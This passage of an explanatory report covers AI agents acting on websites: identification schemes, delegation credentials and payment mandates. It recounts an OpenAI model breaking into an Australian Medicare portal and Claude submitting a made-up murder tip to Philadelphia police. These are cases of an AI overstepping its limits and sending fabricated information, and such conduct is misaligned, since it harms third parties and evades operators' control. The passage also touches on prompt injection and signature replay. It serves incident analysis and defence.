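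On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a website used by Philadelphia police. It was running in an automated Anthropic process in which it made up example tasks and performed them on randomly selected web pages. The tip said the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. Claude left the optional name and contact fields blank. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis could change this view.

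Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data or sending anything destructive. But they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Lists of prohibitions usually have gaps like this. The policy for the shirt would have blocked the tip because it allows searches but no other form submissions. A second model might not have blocked it, since submitting a form fit the task of trying things out on web pages. That model would also have needed to consider how the form would affect the people who received it.

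In the Australian case, OpenAI asked an experimental internal model an ordinary research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). When the model had trouble finding the answer, it gained unauthorized access to Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public files. The portal holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patient records. OpenAI's models also accessed systems at three other Australian agencies.

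A critic that checked only whether an action served the goal might have approved the break-in, because it helped the model look for the spending figures. The critic would also need to check whether someone entitled to permit the action had done so. OpenAI's authority to assign the research did not entitle it to authorize access to the Australian government's private files.

### Who noticed, and when

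Both companies discovered the incidents long after they happened. The Australian dates below come from documents released in parliament and summarized in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Philadelphia dates come from police statements in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
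| The agent acted | June 19, Australian time | July 18 |
| The developer found out | By August 12 | September 28 |
| The developer told the website | September 10 | October 7 |
| Time to discovery | Up to 54 days | 72 days |
| Discovery to notification | At least 29 days | 9 days |

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs and found the Medicare breach. The Australian government had not noticed it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In Philadelphia, the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police didn't know that an AI model had written it until Anthropic told them.

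ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay in notifying Australia to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking the facts is reasonable, but the extra month did not produce a complete account. OpenAI said in its September 10 email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. According to A News, OpenAI's public account listed credentials among the things the model had accessed by the end of September.

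The government was responsible for some of the later delay. OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia provides for security tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff check that inbox once a day and that it also attracts hoaxes. They saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. But OpenAI had described a breach that had already happened as a "security vulnerability", and had written to a general inbox when it could have contacted the government directly.

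### What the companies changed

OpenAI added network restrictions and real-time monitoring that raises an alarm when a model in training or testing interacts with the internet without authorization. It is also reviewing agent tests back to November 2025. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, telling an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it is "better to inform, even with partial information". *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (The News International) reports that OpenAI notified the New South Wales government of another incident within 48 hours.

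Anthropic stopped the testing process that had produced the false tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It ended some public evaluations or moved them offline, and it is fixing training environments that reward models for working around restrictions, which is a likely cause of persistence. Training also has to correct Claude's tendency, which Anthropic found in its earlier cybersecurity incidents, to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. If a model treats a real website as a simulation, it may fail to protect the people who use it.

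Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission official said it is "not optional" for AI companies to immediately disclose incidents and remedy the harm, according to *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (Geo News, 2026).

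### What operators owe other websites

Philadelphia police had only an anonymous tip and no relationship with Anthropic, whereas a shop that receives an unwanted order from an agent can at least contact the customer. The police had not agreed to take part in a test, and nothing on the form told them one was happening. The operator can't rely on a user's consent or the website's terms in such a case, so its duties have to be based on the risk it creates for others.

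The operator should therefore test form submissions on copies of websites, or on sites whose owners have agreed. When using a copy, it should also block the real site. In another of Anthropic's cases, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Copies may miss much of what makes the web difficult, which is a good reason to let agents read live public pages but a much weaker reason to let them send invented information to strangers.

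The operator also has to look for mistakes while an agent is running, because websites usually can't tell that an agent is responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic both had records of their models' actions, but found the incidents only when they reviewed those records weeks later. Ibrahim and Li argue that preventing all misuse is impractical, so detection is essential even for an operator with good preventive controls.

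When something goes wrong, notice should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, says Australia's assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Because a timely notice may be incomplete, the operator can send a short warning at once and correct it later. The warning should include the time, the page and what the agent submitted or accessed, so that the website's staff can find the action among thousands of others. The operator should also help undo the effects, such as the small test file that OpenAI's model created on the Australian government's server.

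Public disclosure can sometimes wait. OpenAI's reporting framework puts incidents that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", and a delay may protect a website that hasn't yet repaired a flaw. But that is no reason to delay a private warning, which the website needs in order to repair the flaw.

Operators should warn the affected website when an agent makes a serious mistake while working for a customer, because the customer may not know about the mistake and the website may not know that an agent was involved. The operator would have to protect the customer's privacy, but it could usually report a false form or unauthorized access without disclosing the conversation that led to it.

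## How can a website tell which agent is acting and for whom?

Philadelphia police received a tip written by an AI model and didn't learn its source until Anthropic told them 81 days later. If agents identified themselves with each request, a website's operator could tell immediately that software had submitted a form and which company to contact.

A website may want to know four things about a visitor: whether it is software, which operator runs it, which user it serves and what it is allowed to do. The shirt retailer might use this information to decide whether to show a CAPTCHA, whom to call when something goes wrong, whose loyalty discount to apply and whether to accept an order. The available methods differ in which of these four things they can establish.

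| Method | Is it software? | Which operator? | Which user? | What may it do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Only if the string is accurate | Easy to fake | No answer | No answer |
| Network address | A hint | A hint, if the operator publishes its addresses | No answer | No answer |
| Login cookie | No answer | No answer | The account holder | Anything the account holder may do |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Yes | The web address that publishes the key | No answer | No answer |
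| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes | An agent registered with Visa | A cardholder, if the agent sends an identity token | Labels the visit as browsing or paying |
| OAuth token with an `act` value | Yes | The agent, and often its software | The account holder | The token's scopes |
| Delegation credential (proposed) | Yes | The agent | The person who delegated | The limits in the credential |

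Even a "yes" in the first column should be read with some care, because the operator's software probably also signs requests while the user is controlling a cloud browser.

### User-agent strings and network addresses

Every browser sends a user-agent string, a line of text that normally names the browser and the operating system. Any program can send any string, so a scraper can pass itself off as ChatGPT, and an agent can look like an ordinary browser. In August 2025, the software developer Simon Willison logged a visit from OpenAI's agent (*ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, 2025). The string described Chrome on a Mac, although another line in the same request gave the operating system as Linux.

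An agent can have an innocent reason to identify itself as an ordinary browser. One built on Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, may need to present itself as Chromium for pages to display properly (Meunier and Major, 2026, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*). Other cases are more contentious, such as Amazon's complaint that Perplexity's Comet browser did not disclose its agent's visits.

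A network address is harder to fake, because the website sends its reply there. An operator can publish a list of its addresses for websites to check. But agents often run on rented servers whose addresses belong to a cloud company, so it is hard to tell from an address who is renting it. Meunier and Major add that buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and the block may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

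An operator could instead agree on a password with each website. This works for a few partners, but not for an agent that might visit any shop on the web. A password shared that widely would also be very hard to replace after a leak.

### How an agent signs a request

Digital signatures remove the need to share a secret. The operator keeps a private key for signing and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to create one. HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), published in February 2024, is a standard for signing parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth, the work of an IETF group, applies this standard to automated visitors. In the version by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, a signed visit to the shirt shop would go like this.

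1. The operator puts its public key in a directory at a standard location on its own website. The directory's address serves as the agent's identity. The operator can replace the key without losing that identity by listing the old and new keys together for a while.

2. The agent puts together a short text describing its request and signs it with the private key.

3. The agent sends the request with three extra headers, which are lines of information that accompany a web request. They contain the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address where the shop can find the key.

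4. The shop, or a security company that handles its traffic, fetches the public key unless it already has a recent copy. It reconstructs the signed text from the request it received, then checks the signature and the expiry time.

In simplified form, the signed text for a shirt search at 2 p.m. UTC on December 5, 2026, might be:

```
site:     shirts.example
method:   GET
path:     /search
agent:    agent.example
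created:  1796479200
expires:  1796482800
key:      (a fingerprint of the public key)
tag:      web-bot-auth
```

If someone intercepted this request and changed `/search` to `/checkout`, the shop would reconstruct a different text and the signature would fail.

However, the draft lets an agent leave the method and path out of its signature. Anyone who copied such a signature could use it for any action on the same site until it expired, so they could attach a signature from a search to a checkout request. To order from the customer's account, they would also need the login cookie. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. The request that Willison logged was safer because its signature covered the site, method and path and expired after one hour.

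The signature also doesn't cover the contents of a submitted form unless the agent adds a digest, a short code calculated from those contents. Without one, the same signature would be valid for an order of one shirt or forty. Meunier and Major don't require a digest because most automated requests only fetch pages. This is a serious omission for a shopping agent, and a shop would be wise to require a digest at checkout.

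When the shop checks the signature, it may find it valid, find it invalid, or be unable to tell, for example because the operator's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise treating a signature that can't be checked differently from an invalid one. Otherwise, an outage at one operator would make all its agents look like impostors.

Small errors can also make a genuine signature fail. SeatGeek, which sells event tickets, wrote its own check for ChatGPT's agent and listed pitfalls such as adding a second set of quotation marks and assuming that the signed parts always come in the same order.

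A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at a certain address signed the text. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether the request is authorized. A fraudster could register a respectable-looking web address, publish a key there and produce valid signatures, so the shop still has to decide which addresses it trusts. It also can't infer anything from a missing signature, since most requests from both people and programs are unsigned.

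The signature may also leave out part of the chain between the user and the shop. If one company's agent uses another company's remote browser, both can sign the request. The shop knows that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not whether the agent authorized the browser to act for it.

### Who signs and who checks

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. Meunier and Major published the current version on September 1, 2026, and it expires in March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. It is a working group document intended to become a standard, so it has more backing at the IETF than the individual OAuth drafts.

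Companies have started signing their agents' requests. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the cloud browser signs its requests, and four companies that protect or host websites (Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel) verify the signatures automatically. A shop that uses Akamai or Cloudflare can then allow the agent by changing its own settings. These instructions cover the cloud browser but not the Chrome extension.

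Google is moving more cautiously. It added instructions for websites in May 2026, according to its *Changelog*, but *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that only some requests from Google's agents are signed, and advises websites to keep checking network addresses and user-agent strings as well. It also suggests that a website that needs to respond quickly could check the signature after responding and penalize the sender's future requests if the check fails. That is sensible when an agent is loading a product page, but if it is placing an order or submitting a police tip, the website would accept the request before checking who sent it.

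These signatures identify the operator's service, not its customer. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists OpenAI as the operator and notes that end users can control the agent, but every signature leads back to chatgpt.com. If two customers send ChatGPT to the same shop, the shop can't use the signatures to determine which customer each agent is acting for.

### What Visa adds for merchants

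Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to give merchants more information about the agents that visit their sites. It builds on Web Bot Auth but requires agents to register with Visa, which lists their keys in its own directory. A merchant that trusts Visa therefore doesn't have to investigate every unfamiliar web address. Mastercard's Agent Pay works similarly.

In *Securing agentic commerce*, Lohe and Allen explain how their employer, Cloudflare, checks these signatures for merchants. The agent adds a tag that labels its request as browsing or paying, and a nonce, a value it uses only once. Cloudflare confirms that the signature headers are present, finds the key, checks the time, rejects any nonce it has recently seen, checks the tag, reconstructs the signed text and verifies the signature. The nonce check prevents someone from reusing a copied signature, which basic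 Web Bot Auth may allow until the signature expires.

The protocol can also identify the customer. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a merchant guide to both card networks, describes a block of data containing an identity token issued by Visa, sometimes with details of the customer's device and location. The agent signs this block with the same key as the request and includes the same nonce, so a thief can't take a customer's identity from one request and attach it to another. After checking the token, the shop can look up the customer and apply a loyalty discount. The agent can also supply a payment credential in a form the shop accepts.

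In *From bot to buyer*, Visa's product chief, Forestell (2025), argues that merchants can't build a separate connection for every AI platform, so Visa aims to require little or no new code. Forestell has an interest in merchants choosing this protocol, but the point is a good one because most shops have little reason to build anything for agents. Visa doesn't expect signatures to be enough on their own. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that it is combining the protocol with Akamai's analysis of visitors' behavior.

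Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) goes further and tells merchants they can verify that an agent "has the user's permission to act". This claim is too strong because the agent's software chooses the tag. An agent that had lost the instruction "don't buy it" would label its request as a payment and sign it correctly. The tag shows the merchant what the agent is trying to do, but the merchant could detect a mistake only by comparing the tag with what the user had asked for.

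A Mastercard rule might have helped more with the shirt. In its guide for merchants, Mastercard says that agents can't pay with a card the customer has stored at the shop, even after logging in, because the bank couldn't tell that an agent was involved. The agent would have needed a separate payment credential, giving the user or the operator another chance to stop it. But the shop can apply this rule only to agents it recognizes.

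### Credentials that name the user and set limits

In January 2025, South and colleagues proposed an extension to OAuth that includes a credential that would let a website answer all four questions at once. The credential combines the user's identity, the agent's identity and a signed grant of permission. The user's identity might be based on an email account, a workplace login or a stronger form of digital ID.

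The main advantage of a delegation credential is that the website can check the limits on what the agent may do. If the credential allowed only searching, a shop could refuse an order from an agent that had misunderstood its task.

The credential can also describe what the agent can't do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary account. The agent can't process video, so it bases a diagnosis on the written records and misses a specialist's recorded assessment. Its standard warning that it did not use all the information goes unread. If the credential had listed the limitation, the portal could have asked for a person to review the recording.

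A user could hold separate credentials for work and private life, so that a website could reject an attempt to use work documents in a personal form. This works only if the website understands and enforces the permissions, as it must with a detailed OAuth token.

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that keys are not enough, because a key proves only that someone has it. A thief could use a stolen key, or an operator could replace the agent's code while keeping the same key. The paper's system, BAID, would also establish which person is operating the agent and which program is running. It stores the owner's biometric data, such as facial features, in the agent's settings and checks the operator against it. It then records the link between the owner and the agent on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that is very hard to alter.

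To prove which program is running, BAID uses a zero-knowledge proof, a method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. The agent first registers a commitment C, a kind of fingerprint of its program. Later, it sends a proof π that the program turned a public input x, together with some private data, into an output y. The website calculates

Verify(vk, C, x, y, π) = accept or reject

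where vk is a public verification key. If the website accepts, it knows that the registered program produced the output, but it doesn't see the program's code or the private data. The user's permissions come in a separate signed credential, so BAID also needs something like the grant in the earlier proposal.

South and colleagues offer a design, example uses and a legal analysis, but they do not list measurements of a working system among their contributions. Lin and colleagues built a prototype and report that verification takes milliseconds. That would be fast enough for a checkout, but producing a proof usually takes longer than verifying it, sometimes far longer. A prototype also can't show whether shops would adopt a system that requires blockchains and biometric checks.

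BAID's extra guarantees protect better against theft and substitution than against mistakes. Lin and colleagues expect the identity check to prevent attackers from hijacking an agent with commands. The check could stop a stranger who picks up the user's phone, but a prompt injection arrives on a web page while the rightful owner is using the agent, so the user would still pass the check. The registered program could also run exactly as written and still misread "find a shirt" as "buy a shirt". For most shops, a signed list of what the agent may do would be more useful than proof of which code it runs.

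### Blocking and charging identified agents

Websites can more easily block an agent that identifies itself. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) object that websites already block agents or give them worse service, often in secret, and rarely distinguish a malicious bot from an agent acting for a customer. With reliable signatures, a shop could exclude a rival's agent, charge an operator for access or show that operator's agents different prices.

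Pattison and colleagues propose a bargain with three parts. People could normally use an agent wherever they are entitled to go themselves. Agents would state their purpose and whom they act for, and websites would disclose how they treat agents. Websites would restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, using the least restrictive means available.

The bargain is attractive, but so far only the agents' half of it has a technical standard. Web Bot Auth specifies how an agent identifies itself, but not how a website should respond. An operator that signs its requests today makes its agent easier to block and may get nothing in return.

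Anonymity doesn't protect agents very well either. A website that can't tell a customer's agent from a scraper may block both, as Walmart did with Muse. A recognized signature could prevent such accidents, so identification is clearly useful for agents that websites want to admit. If a website would rather exclude an agent, the outcome depends on law and bargaining power, which a signature can't change.

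Mastercard's guide encourages merchants to offer personalized prices to customers they recognize through an agent. The intent is loyalty discounts, but a shop could also use a customer's history to estimate how much they would pay. A user who wants the cheapest shirt may therefore prefer an agent that identifies its operator while browsing but doesn't identify the user until checkout.

### Following a user from site to site

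If every user's agent had its own permanent key, shops could compare records and work out where else that person had been. Meunier and Major therefore advise against keys tied to individuals and recommend keys that represent a company or a role. Millions of ChatGPT users can share one operator's identity, so its signature reveals little about any of them. A person who runs an agent from their own web address shares that identity with no one, so the signature would identify them at every shop they visit.

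The privacy risk is greater when the agent also identifies the customer. With the customer's consent, Visa's protocol can pass on email addresses, phone numbers and loyalty numbers. Mastercard's guide lists tracking across merchants as a risk. Its remedy is to instruct merchants to use the identifiers only for their intended purpose, but a merchant could ignore that instruction.

Selective disclosure is a partial technical answer. It lets a user prove one fact from a credential and hide the rest. In one common method, the company that issues the credential doesn't sign the facts directly. For each fact, it calculates a digest such as

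digest = SHA-256(random value, "over 18", "yes")

and signs the list of digests. To buy wine, the agent reveals only this fact and its random value. The shop repeats the calculation and looks for the result in the signed list. It sees digests for the user's name and birthday too, but the random values prevent it from working out the facts by trying every possible date. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a system for recording what a customer authorized, uses this approach so that the shop and the bank each see only what they need.

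Two shops could still recognize the same signed list if the user showed it to both. The issuer can prevent this by supplying many single-use copies, and some more advanced signatures let the user generate a new proof each time. Neither method helps much when both shops also need a delivery address. Cryptography also can't stop a shop from refusing to sell unless the agent reveals more than the purchase requires.

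### New gatekeepers

Anyone can publish a key under Web Bot Auth. But few shops will evaluate thousands of unfamiliar operators, so most will rely on someone else's list. Cloudflare maintains a directory of agents, helped write the Web Bot Auth draft and checks signatures for both Visa's and Mastercard's protocols. Lohe and Allen describe a planned setting that would let agents registered with either card network pass a shop's other bot defenses automatically. An agent from a small developer missing from these lists might be unable to shop even with a valid signature.

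Defenders of signatures can fairly reply that security companies already act as gatekeepers. These companies judge visitors by network address and behavior, and outsiders have difficulty challenging their decisions. A signing key also costs much less than a block of network addresses. The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) would let any agent publish a standard description of its identity, purpose and expected number of requests. Different organizations could use these descriptions to compile competing lists of agents.

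This would help, but some agents could still be shut out of the market even if the format is open. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* is about recognizing "Visa-approved" agents, so Visa decides who qualifies. The danger would be smaller if the companies that run these lists published their criteria, explained refusals and allowed appeals, and if shops used more than one list.

### A verified agent with an unwanted order

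Suppose the shirt retailer had adopted all the deployed methods. The signature comes from a well-known operator, the agent is registered with Visa, the identity token matches the customer, the nonce is new and the tag marks the request as a payment. The order passes every check, but the retailer can still ship a shirt that the user had told the agent not to buy. The signature proves who sent the order but not that the user wanted it, because the signed content did not include the user's instruction.

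## What record would show that a particular action was authorized?

A record that could settle the shirt dispute would connect the user, the agent, the instruction, the limits that follow from it, the action and the result. The operator, the retailer and the payment service each hold only part of this information, so an investigator might have to match their logs by time and amount to show that they concern the same task.

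In Fortune, Luitel compares this with a problem from doctoral research on data breaches. Tracking an organization through years of records required a stable identifier, and when the identifier changed or failed to match, the organization's history split into several incomplete ones. The record of an agent's purchase can split in the same way, because the retailer may recognize the operator but not the particular agent, and the payment service may list the customer under a different label.

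### Luitel's five conditions

Luitel sets five conditions for a record that could be used to hold an agent's operator, a shop and a payment service accountable, and ordinary logs meet them poorly.

| Condition | Ordinary records of the shirt order |
|---|---|
| A verifiable link between the account, the agent at that time and the task | The operator may have all three, but the retailer can't verify them |
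| Limits specific to the task | "Do not buy it" is a sentence in the operator's conversation log |
| A verifiable link across the whole transaction | The companies share no task number |
| A check before each action | The retailer checks the login and the card, but not the task |
| Records that reveal later changes | Each company can usually edit its own database |

In Luitel's design, the operator signs a record of the account, agent and task. It also keeps the original request and translates it into limits that other companies' systems can enforce. For the shirt, the agent might be allowed to search for 15 minutes, but not to buy anything or pass purchasing power to another agent. The user approves these limits before the agent starts.

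The check before each action and the limits it relies on help the user most because they can prevent the order. The other conditions mainly help people find out afterwards what went wrong.

The AI AGENT Act, a bill US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require some agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying delegation and keeping auditable records. Luitel points out that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence that connects the different companies' systems, so an operator might comply by keeping a thorough log of its own.

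### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what a user has authorized an agent to buy or pay. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two types. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card or account, and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

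The agent drafts both mandates but can't approve them. It passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen run by software that doesn't use a language model, such as a phone wallet or a separate part of the operator's app. The trusted surface shows the user the contents, checks the user's identity, perhaps with a fingerprint, and creates the signature.

Suppose the user does want the blue shirt and is still in the app. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a process like this.

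1. The agent puts the shirt in a cart. The shop returns a signed checkout that lists the shirt, the delivery charge and the total of $33.90.

2. The agent drafts the two mandates. The trusted surface shows them to the user and signs them if the user approves.

3. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which is the wallet or other service that holds the card. The provider verifies the mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.

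4. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the mandate matches the cart it created, and then starts the payment.

5. The shop's payment processor checks that the Payment Mandate belongs to this checkout. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt, even if they reject the purchase.

Both mandates contain the same fingerprint of the cart:

checkout hash = BASE64URL(SHA-256(signed checkout))

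If the agent swapped the shirt for a coat after the user approved, the shop's new checkout would have a different hash and the mandate would no longer match it. The payment companies get the hash without the list of items, so they can tie the payment to the order without learning what the user bought.

According to the specification, an ordinary checkout page can often serve the same purpose as a mandate when the user is there to approve the final cart. Mandates are more useful when the user has left.

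### A purchase after the user has left

Suppose the shirt is too expensive today, and the user asks the agent to buy it when the total falls below $30. There is no final cart to approve yet, so the user signs limits instead. AP2 calls these mandates "open". In simplified form, they might be:

```
open Checkout Mandate
  shop:       Example Shirts
  items:      1 x blue-oxford-medium
  agent key:  (public key of shopping-agent-17)
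  expires:    December 12, 2026

open Payment Mandate
  pay to:     Example Shirts
  amount:     at most 2999 cents, USD
  use with:   (hash of the open Checkout Mandate)
  agent key:  (the same key)
  expires:    December 12, 2026
```

When the price falls, the agent assembles a cart, signs "closed" mandates for that exact purchase with its own key, and sends them with the user's open mandates. The shop checks the item and the seller, while the payment companies check the amount and the payee. A $28 shirt with $5.90 delivery would fail, because the limit applies to the final amount. If the shop's software doesn't recognize a limit, it must treat the limit as unmet. The shop can then ask that the user come back and approve the purchase directly.

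| Document | Who writes it | Whose key signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout with items and price | Shop | The shop's | Shop, when the mandate arrives |
| Closed mandates, user present | Agent | The user's or the operator's | Shop and payment companies |
| Open mandates for a later purchase | Agent | The user's or the operator's | Shop and payment companies |
| Closed mandates, user absent | Agent | The agent's | Shop and payment companies |
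| Receipts | Shop and payment processor | Their own | Anyone who reviews a dispute |

AP2 assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. This defense is weaker for repeat purchases, because it relies on the operator's fixed software to stop the agent from using one open mandate for several orders at once. Payment companies may refuse the extra payments, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

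The documentation is also inconsistent about the units of a spending limit. It defines the maximum amount in cents, but one example gives a maximum of 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. Two companies that followed different parts of the documentation could disagree about a limit by a factor of 100.

### The user's key or the operator's

The middle rows of the table allow either the user's key or the operator's, and which one was used could decide a dispute. The user's key belongs to a credential in the user's wallet, and an outside issuer vouches for that credential. In the other arrangement, which AP2 calls the Trusted Agent Provider model, the operator signs on the user's behalf and must prevent the agent from using the operator's key except through the trusted surface.

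The operator's signature shows that the operator recorded an approval. That may satisfy a shop that trusts the operator, but if the user denies having approved anything, the operator is vouching for its own conduct. A signature made with the user's key is stronger evidence, but it has limits too. The American Arbitration Association's *Identity, Trust and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* notes that blockchain records can show which key signed a transaction but not which person the key belongs to.

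### When a signed limit would have stopped the order

The original user asked for a search, so the agent should never have drafted a mandate. A shop that follows AP2 must have a suitable Checkout Mandate before it completes an agent's order, so it would have refused this one. Requiring a mandate is safer than passing along the instruction "don't buy it", because an agent that loses track of the instruction would still lack permission to buy.

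The same rule would deal with the permission from November. A mandate for one pair of socks wouldn't match a shirt, whereas a token with the `orders:write` scope would allow both. But the shop has to enforce the rule on every route to its checkout. Otherwise, a browser agent with the user's login cookie could still press "place order" on the ordinary page without a mandate.

These checks would not detect a mistranslated instruction. Suppose the agent turned "find a shirt for less than $30, but don't buy it" into permission to buy one blue shirt for at most $29.99, and the user approved it with a fingerprint without noticing the change. The order for a $28 shirt would still fail, but only because delivery raised the total to $33.90. With free delivery, it would pass every check, and the companies would hold valid signatures for a purchase the user had forbidden.

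The signature on an AP2 mandate can only show that someone approved the text, which the agent writes. AP2's documentation therefore goes too far when it describes mandates as proof of the user's intent. No standard field holds the user's original words, so investigators would have to find the request in the operator's logs to discover that the mandate's limits misstated it.

### How far AP2 has got

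Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group known for its work on passkeys. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that version 0.2, which added purchases without the user present, still has a pre-release number. The alliance plans to evaluate and develop AP2 further, according to FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, so the final standard may differ.

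Developers can already run sample agents with simulated payments. Shops can support mandates through the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a wider standard for shopping through agents, but under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, mandates are active only when both the shop and the agent's platform declare support. A shop that supports only the ordinary web checkout gives a browser agent no signed cart to attach a mandate to.

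### What other payment systems prove

Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent to work with AP2. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026) describes a chain of signatures that starts with the issuer of the card credential. The issuer certifies a key on the user's device for about a year. The user's key then signs either a final purchase, with a signature valid for about 15 minutes, or a set of limits, valid for 24 hours to 30 days. If the user has set limits, the agent signs its eventual choice with its own key, and the shop and card network have about five minutes to use it.

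A Verifiable Intent record can prove that a purchase fell within limits signed on the user's device. Software can enforce limits on the amount, payee and merchant, but the product's name, brand, color and size are only descriptive, so a user who asked for a blue shirt could get a green one with a valid record. The specification is a version 0.1 draft and does not cover dispute resolution. When Verifiable Intent launched, Mastercard planned to build it into Agent Pay within months, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and Google launch Verifiable Intent*.

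OpenAI and Stripe take a simpler approach in the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* says they created with Meta. The user selects a product in ChatGPT and clicks "Buy". According to OpenAI's *Key concepts*, OpenAI sets the maximum charge and expiry from that selection, and the shop's payment company returns a single-use token. In the sample request in Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, the token is also tied to one shop and one checkout session.

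The token proves that the payment company allowed a charge of up to that amount for that checkout. The sample has no field for the user's signature or instruction, so evidence that the user clicked "Buy" has to come from OpenAI's or the shop's records. This evidence is adequate for a purchase the user has just made on screen, but it would be much weaker for showing what a user wanted from an agent that shopped overnight.

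American Express published a framework called Intent Intelligence on October 13, 2026. The customer approves the instructions and limits, and American Express issues a "Proof of Intent Token" before the agent gets a payment credential. This lets the card issuer compare the purchase with the approved limits in advance. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), the framework has no live integrations. The company warns that its planned protection against agent errors may not cover subjective instructions, such as a request for the "best" product. Signing such a request does not make it precise enough for software to check.

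PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for card payments, is working on a way for all the companies in a card payment to see what the customer authorized. EMVCo has released a draft for comment.

### Recording what the user saw

A signature on a set of limits is hard to interpret without the screen that the user saw. Liu and colleagues address this in the draft that would let a website enforce a rule on each of an agent's requests. Their access token would include "authorization evidence", a record made when the user approves the rule. This record would contain what the authorization server displayed, how the user confirmed it, the server's signature and a trail that connects the approval to its meaning.

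For a website, this is better evidence than a bare list of permissions. If the screen displayed "Find shirts" while the token allowed purchases, the mismatch would be visible in one document. The token can also carry the user's identifiers at both the operator and the shop, which would help with the mismatched labels that Luitel describes. The token can't show that the user read the screen. Because the server that displayed the text also signs the evidence, a dishonest or faulty server could record a screen that the user never saw. The draft, which the IETF has not endorsed, expires on January 7, 2027.

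Consent receipts are an older idea, with the advantage that the user gets a copy. A receipt records which organization collects personal data, what data it collects and why, and when the person agreed. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group that works on digital identity, published a specification for consent receipts in 2018, and the International Organization for Standardization issued one for consent records and receipts in 2023.

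These standards concern the use of personal data, so a receipt might show that the user let an agent read their order history but not whether they let it order a shirt. An operator could use the same format to send the user a receipt for each task: "Search for shirts under $30 for 15 minutes. No purchases." If the agent then bought something, the user would have their own evidence of the limit.

### Recording the terms an agent accepts

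An agent can stay within the user's limits and still agree to terms the user would have rejected. PYMNTS gives the example of a user who asks for a vacation under $3,000. The agent may choose a nonrefundable fare and add travel insurance without asking, and there may be no record of which choices the user made.

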